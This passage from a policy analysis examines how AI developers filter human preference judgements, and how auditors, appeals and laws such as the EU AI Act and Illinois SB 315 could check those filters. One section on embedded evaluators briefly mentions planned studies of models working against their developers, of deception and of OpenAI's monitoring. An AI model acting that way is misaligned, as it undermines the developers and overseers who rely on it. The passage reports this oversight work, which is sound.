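AI developers could similarly ask whether a filter would treat a judgement differently if the person had chosen the other answer. A check for whether someone played a video passes this test, as does a rule that removes anyone who answers in under a second. A committee of reward models fails, because it flags Ruth's vote for the apology but would have kept her vote for the short refusal. This may be justified for factual questions, but for questions of taste it filters people's votes by opinion.

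The test isn't sufficient by itself, because a speed limit could pass it and still remove more people from one group than another. The FTC's rule is also meant only to prevent businesses from misleading customers about the reviews they display. It doesn't require a business to publish every honest review, and customers can't sue under it. Training labels aren't displayed reviews, so the rule doesn't cover them. But its main idea would apply to a developer that removes the preferences it doesn't like and then advertises its model as reflecting what users prefer.

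### What AI developers could adopt

The safeguards in Article 23 best suit filters that exclude annotators, because both concern excluding a person. They are harder to apply to filters on users' feedback, and hardest to apply to filters that discard single judgements.

| Safeguard | Removing an annotator | Ignoring a user | Discarding single judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | A message that identifies the problem before removal | A notice in the app, if the company can still identify the account | Impractical for each judgement |
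| Criteria | A published list of the kinds of evidence used, with examples | The same | A published description of each filter and its purpose |
| Time limit | A date when the person can return or retake a test | An automatic end date | A date for rechecking old decisions |
| Statistics | People removed and judgements lost | Share of ratings ignored | Share deleted, reversed or outvoted |

None of this would be very expensive for a labelling vendor, which already messages its annotators and records their scores. A warning would have to come before the final decision to be useful. For serious fraud, the vendor could pause an annotator's work immediately and still let them respond before closing the account.

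Ruth's preference also differs from a notice in that someone who submits a notice is asking the platform to decide about one identified post, whereas her preference is one of perhaps millions of training labels and isn't a request for any particular decision. Even if the developer counts it in full, the chatbot may go on recommending short refusals. Statistics on what the filters removed and a way for annotators to question the rule would therefore be more useful than a reasoned reply about every label.

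Platforms can also check a notice against the law, though some cases are hard. Developers have no comparable outside standard for judging a rater's preference between two refusals. A developer could reasonably call a rater's answer manifestly unfounded if it puts Paris in Germany, but not if the rater favours a refusal with an apology. Developers should therefore use an Article 23-style suspension for spam, fraud and repeated factual errors, and should not count differences of taste as grounds for it.

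Time limits also undo less of the exclusion in AI training than in content moderation. When a suspension ends, the platform resumes reading the person's notices, and it can still act on most of the posts she would have reported. X can recalculate a note's score with ratings it previously left out. An AI developer can readmit Ruth after three months, but any model it trained in the meantime will have learned without her votes. To correct that, the developer would have to keep the discarded votes and retrain the model.

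## Auditing the filter and appealing against it

If a developer keeps a record of the votes its filter discards, others can check whether the filter was right. An audit tests how the filter treats everyone's work, and an appeal reopens one person's case. A developer needs both, because people can't appeal against deletions they never hear about, and an auditor who draws a random sample will probably miss any one person's case.

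### Testing a filter step by step

The auditor starts with the raw annotator-level labels, including work the vendor rejected before delivery. A developer may unknowingly hand over a file that its vendor has already cleaned, so the auditor should compare the total with an unfiltered record, such as the vendor's list of completed tasks. If annotators completed 52,000 tasks, but the file contains 50,000 judgements and the discard log accounts for another 1,200, then 800 judgements are missing and someone has to explain why.

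Next, the auditor reruns the filter with the developer's own settings, which should discard the same judgements as before. If it doesn't, the developer has probably described the rule wrongly or made exceptions by hand. The auditor then tries looser and stricter cut-offs and, at each one, compares removal rates between groups and counts the people affected. If a gap between groups appears only at the strictest setting, the developer can easily close it by loosening the cut-off.

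None of this shows whether the discarded judgements were any good. To find out, the auditor needs a panel of people to re-review a random sample of them. To keep the panel blind, the auditor should mix in judgements the filter kept and hide both the filter's decisions and any model's scores. The developer also shouldn't recruit the panel through the screening under test, because people chosen for agreeing with the researchers would mostly confirm the researchers' opinion.

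The panel should judge whether a careful person who understood the task could have voted for the apology, as Ruth did. If its members say only whether they agree with her, the review is just another majority vote, and she will probably lose again. The panel also needs to see the annotator's comments, timing and answers to repeated items, because a random click for the apology looks exactly like Ruth's vote.

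In the last step, the auditor trains reward models on the full data, on the filtered data, and on data missing the same number of judgements as the filter discards, but chosen at random, since having less data can also change a model. Each version needs several training runs because two runs on identical data can differ slightly. The auditor then compares the versions on contested prompts, using new judgements from careful people whom the filter never scored.

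Suppose 30% of those people prefer the apology. If the unfiltered model predicts 34% and the filtered one 30%, the filter has probably removed random clicks, which pull every result towards 50%. If the unfiltered model predicts 30% and the filtered one 14%, the filter has removed about half of the dissent.

### Estimating how many judgements were wrongly discarded

Suppose a filter discarded 5,000 judgements and the panel re-reviews 400 of them, chosen at random. It finds that 60 are valid dissent and the other 340 are careless, mistaken or spam. The estimated share of valid dissent is 60/400, or 15%, and the usual formula gives the margin of error:

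margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n) = 1.96 × √(0.15 × 0.85/400) ≈ 0.035

In this formula, p is the share found in the sample and n is the sample size. The factor 1.96 gives a 95% interval, so if the auditor repeated the sampling many times, about 95% of the ranges would contain the true share. In this example, the range is 11.5% to 18.5%. This means about 575 to 925 of the 5,000 judgements were wrongly dropped, with a best estimate of 750.

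The auditor can learn more from the same sample by sorting it. Suppose the filter removed every annotator with a MACE competence score below 0.7, and the auditor sampled 8% of the discarded judgements in each score band.

| Annotator's competence | Judgements discarded | Re-reviewed | Valid dissent | Share valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.3 | 1,200 | 96 | 3 | 3% |
| 0.3 to 0.5 | 1,400 | 112 | 10 | 9% |
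| 0.5 to 0.7 | 2,400 | 192 | 47 | 24% |

Most of the valid judgements that the filter discards come from annotators in the top band. Lowering the cut-off to 0.5 would restore about 590 valid judgements and about 1,810 bad ones. A developer might reasonably refuse that trade on questions of fact. On questions of taste, it could ask the annotators in that band to redo some of their work before deciding.

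The margin of 3.5 points is correct only if the 400 judgements are independent, which is doubtful when a filter has discarded everything from certain annotators. If the judgements came from 50 annotators with eight each, a careful annotator would probably have made several of the valid ones. To correct for this, statisticians multiply the variance by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of judgements per person and ρ is how strongly one person's results resemble each other. With m = 8 and ρ = 0.3, the margin grows to 6.2 points, and the range widens to about 440 to 1,060 judgements.

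Panels also make mistakes, which the auditor can measure by planting random clicks that the filter also flagged, and dissenting answers from people who had explained their choices well. If the panel accepts 5% of the random clicks and 90% of the careful answers, the corrected share is (0.15 − 0.05)/(0.90 − 0.05), or 11.8%, which is about 590 judgements instead of 750.

Small groups need a larger sample than their share of the discarded judgements would give them. If a tenth of those judgements came from one group, only about 40 of the 400 sampled would be theirs. If 12 of those 40 were valid, the group's estimated rate would be 30%, with a margin of error of 14 points. Sampling 200 from the small group and 200 from everyone else would reduce that margin to about six points. To get the overall rate, the auditor would then have to weight the two results by each group's share of all discarded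 judgements.

The 15% figure is the share of discards that were wrong, not the share of valid dissent that was lost. If the filter dropped 750 valid dissenting judgements and kept 1,500, it removed a third of the valid dissent. The auditor can measure this loss only if the panel also reviews kept judgements.

### Audit duties in the EU and Illinois

The EU's AI Act requires a conformity assessment to check that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements before it goes on the market. Under Article 43, the providers of most systems listed in Annex III, including hiring tools, carry out this assessment themselves. Outside assessors, known as notified bodies, mainly examine some biometric systems and products that already need an outside check, such as medical devices.

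Where a notified body is involved, Annex VII entitles it to full access to the training, validation and testing datasets, as far as its task requires. If a system fails the assessment because of its training data, the provider must retrain it before applying again, which is an unusually strong remedy.

Discarded judgements are less clearly covered, because the Act defines training data as data used to fit a system's parameters, and these judgements were never used for that. A provider could hand over the cleaned file and call it complete. The notified body can demand further evidence or tests, so it could still ask for the rest, but only if it suspected that something was missing. These assessments won't start before December 2027 and don't cover general-purpose models.

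Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315), signed in July 2026, is the first state law to make large AI developers hire an independent auditor every year, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The audits begin on January 1, 2028, and apply to developers that build the most advanced models and have revenue above $500 million, according to Latham & Watkins. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the act, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the audits as a shift away from relying on what developers report about themselves.

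But the auditor checks compliance with the act, which is about catastrophic risk. Developers must publish and follow a framework of protocols for managing that risk (DLA Piper, 2026). LegiScan's *IL SB0315* lists the framework's subjects as risk assessment, mitigations, cybersecurity, internal governance, outside evaluations and the company's own use of its models. Human feedback isn't one of them. An auditor might still examine a filter if the developer relied on it for a safeguard. For example, a company might use experts' ratings to train a model to refuse requests about biological weapons, and discarding the strictest ratings would weaken that safeguard. A filter that removed every vote for an apologetic refusal would almost certainly be outside the audit.

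### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In late 2026 two developers voluntarily gave outsiders more access than either law requires. On October 15, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company can't share training information publicly because it is commercially sensitive, and presents evaluators' access as the alternative. A filter's thresholds would be training information of this kind.

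The six METR researchers have Anthropic laptops and internal tools, Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* ("Anthropic lets independent researchers look under the hood with employee-level access"). Anthropic can't veto what they publish but can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

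OpenAI followed on November 16 with four organisations, as OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out. Its terms, which Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes at length, include access to "training and evaluation data" where an assessment needs it. So training data can be within scope, but each assessor has a particular question to answer:

- Apollo Research will examine, among other things, whether training rewarded models for working against their developers. It has six people and four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), and will see relevant training data and records of changes to training.
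- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, and plans a separate test of the company's monitoring.
- Goodfire will study the models' internal workings, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.
- Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's tests for problems such as deception and manipulation.

Of the four, Apollo seems the most likely to come across a filter on human feedback, because if a reward model encouraged bad behaviour, someone would want to know which preferences had trained it. But none of them is responsible for finding out whose judgements OpenAI discarded.

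Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce may ask for more access but that OpenAI decides whether to grant it, and that Transluce's position is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the assessors' access was very narrow and that none of them could read the company's internal messages. That would seriously hamper an audit of a filter, since the reason for a threshold may exist only in a chat between two engineers. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time.

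Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) likewise says that nobody has yet settled what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. Questions about how developers treat human feedback would be easier to add to an assessor's list now than after a standard has left them out. Embedded evaluators could do most of the work described above if the developer has kept the raw data.

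### Appeals that restore pay and data

Ruth's appeal should begin with the vendor giving her reasons she can respond to, including a few of the chats that she flagged but most people passed. The vendor can choose chats that aren't secret test questions, or retire a few test questions to use as examples.

Someone who didn't set the rule should then review the work, because an engineer who picked a cut-off of 0.7 has a reason to think that a score of 0.69 deserves removal. The reviewer should read Ruth's answers before seeing her score, and should be able to overturn the decision, not just recommend overturning it. A small vendor with nobody independent on its staff could send the case to the developer or to another vendor. Two weeks is a sensible limit for the review, since EU law already sets that limit for reviews of platforms' decisions about workers.

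If Ruth wins her appeal, she needs her account back, payment for any rejected work, and a corrected score so the next filter doesn't remove her for the same reason. She should also be compensated for the weeks she couldn't work, perhaps based on her usual earnings.

Restoring her pay doesn't restore her influence on the model. The vendor usually controls pay and the developer controls the training data, so their contract has to require the vendor to report every successful appeal to the developer. The developer then puts her judgements back into the dataset for the next training run. Retraining a model immediately for one person's 300 votes would be disproportionate. But if her appeal exposes a faulty rule that dropped 750 valid judgements, the developer should check everyone the rule affected, including those who never complained, and consider retraining the reward model.

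Vendors shouldn't use appeals to estimate how often a filter is wrong. Suppose a vendor removes 100 people, ten appeal and six win. The error rate could be lower than 60%, because people with good cases are more likely to appeal, but higher than 6%, because some honest annotators will have found other work or given up. Reviewing a random sample of the other 90 would give a much better estimate.

A full appeal over a single deleted judgement would not be worthwhile. An annotator's account could show how many of her judgements each filter discarded and let her request a re-review of a small sample. A union or group of annotators could ask for the same check on a whole filtering rule. Ordinary users would have to rely on published totals and audits if the company has separated their feedback from their identities.

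### Cost and trade secrets

Developers can audit a filter without re-reviewing millions of discards, because the margin of error depends far more on the size of the sample than on the number of discards. A sample of 400 from 14 million discarded judgements would give the same margin of 3.5 points as 400 from 5,000. If three people each spend two minutes on every one of those 400 and on another 200 planted or retained judgements, the panel needs 60 hours, which costs $2,400 at $40 an hour.

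Sampling is cheap only for estimating an overall rate. Quadrupling the sample only halves the margin of error, and a margin of 3.5 percentage points on 14 million judgements is 490,000 judgements. Training the extra reward models will usually cost more than the panel, and appeals become more expensive as a vendor removes more people. Large developers can afford these costs. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in capacity to evaluate AI. A start-up with one dataset could reasonably do the panel review and skip the extra training.

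The objection about trade secrets is harder to dismiss. In its first report under its new access, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR says that it could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information that could help other developers move faster. METR listed the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers at least know where they have to trust METR.

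This should be less of a problem for a filter audit, because its main results are totals that reveal little about the method. Some protections in OpenAI's agreements are worth copying. Apollo's terms don't let OpenAI request a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable, and Transluce will give its full findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. That committee can at least question managers about what the public version leaves out, though it isn't a regulator.

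### Privacy and sensitive data

An audit also creates a privacy risk. A file that links a rater's age, religion and location to thousands of her opinions could identify her even without her name. Such a file could harm her more than the filter does, especially if she has rated political or religious material.

One solution is to keep the two kinds of information apart. An independent body could ask annotators about their backgrounds and store the answers under code numbers. The auditor would send it the code numbers of the people the filter removed and receive only totals for each group, with very small groups left out. The vendor and developer would never learn Ruth's religion. Answering should be voluntary, and the auditor should report how many people declined, because they may differ from those who answered.

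In Europe, Article 9 of the GDPR also limits what anyone may ask, because it generally prohibits processing data about racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious beliefs, trade union membership, health and sexual orientation, among other things. It doesn't list age, gender, education or native language, so an auditor can check whether the filter's effects differ by those traits without falling under Article 9, though the rest of the GDPR still applies.

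Explicit consent is one exception to the ban. But consent has to be free, and an annotator may not feel free to refuse a platform that controls her access to work. Collecting the answers through an independent body would also help with this problem.

The AI Act now offers another exception. It originally let only providers of high-risk systems use sensitive data to detect and correct bias. The Digital Omnibus replaced that rule with Article 4a, which also covers providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. Article 4a has been in force since July 27, 2026, so developers may collect this data well before the delayed duty to examine high-risk systems for bias begins.

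The exception applies only if the processing is strictly necessary and other data, such as synthetic or anonymised data, would be inadequate, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The company must also limit reuse of the data, apply state-of-the-art security and delete the data once it has corrected the bias. DLA Piper notes that a developer must meet all of these safeguards. Mondaq reports that the EU's data protection authorities raised concerns about this part of the proposal in January and warned that the changes mustn't lower the protection of fundamental rights.

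It is uncertain how far Article 4a covers feedback filters. For high-risk systems, it refers to biases that could harm health, safety or fundamental rights, or lead to unlawful discrimination. That would easily include a filter that made a hiring tool less accurate for one ethnic group, but it might not include one that made a chatbot's refusals blunter than one religious group would like. A labelling vendor that only sells human judgements may also fall outside the article, because it may not be a provider or deployer of an AI system.

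The duty to delete makes it harder for an auditor to compare one year with the next. Keeping the group totals and deleting the individual answers would solve most of this problem, and the independent body could ask annotators again before the next audit. An auditor could also avoid asking about religion by clustering annotators by how they answer and checking whether the filter removes one cluster more often than the others. But if a cluster effectively reveals people's religion or politics, Article 9 may apply to the clustering too.
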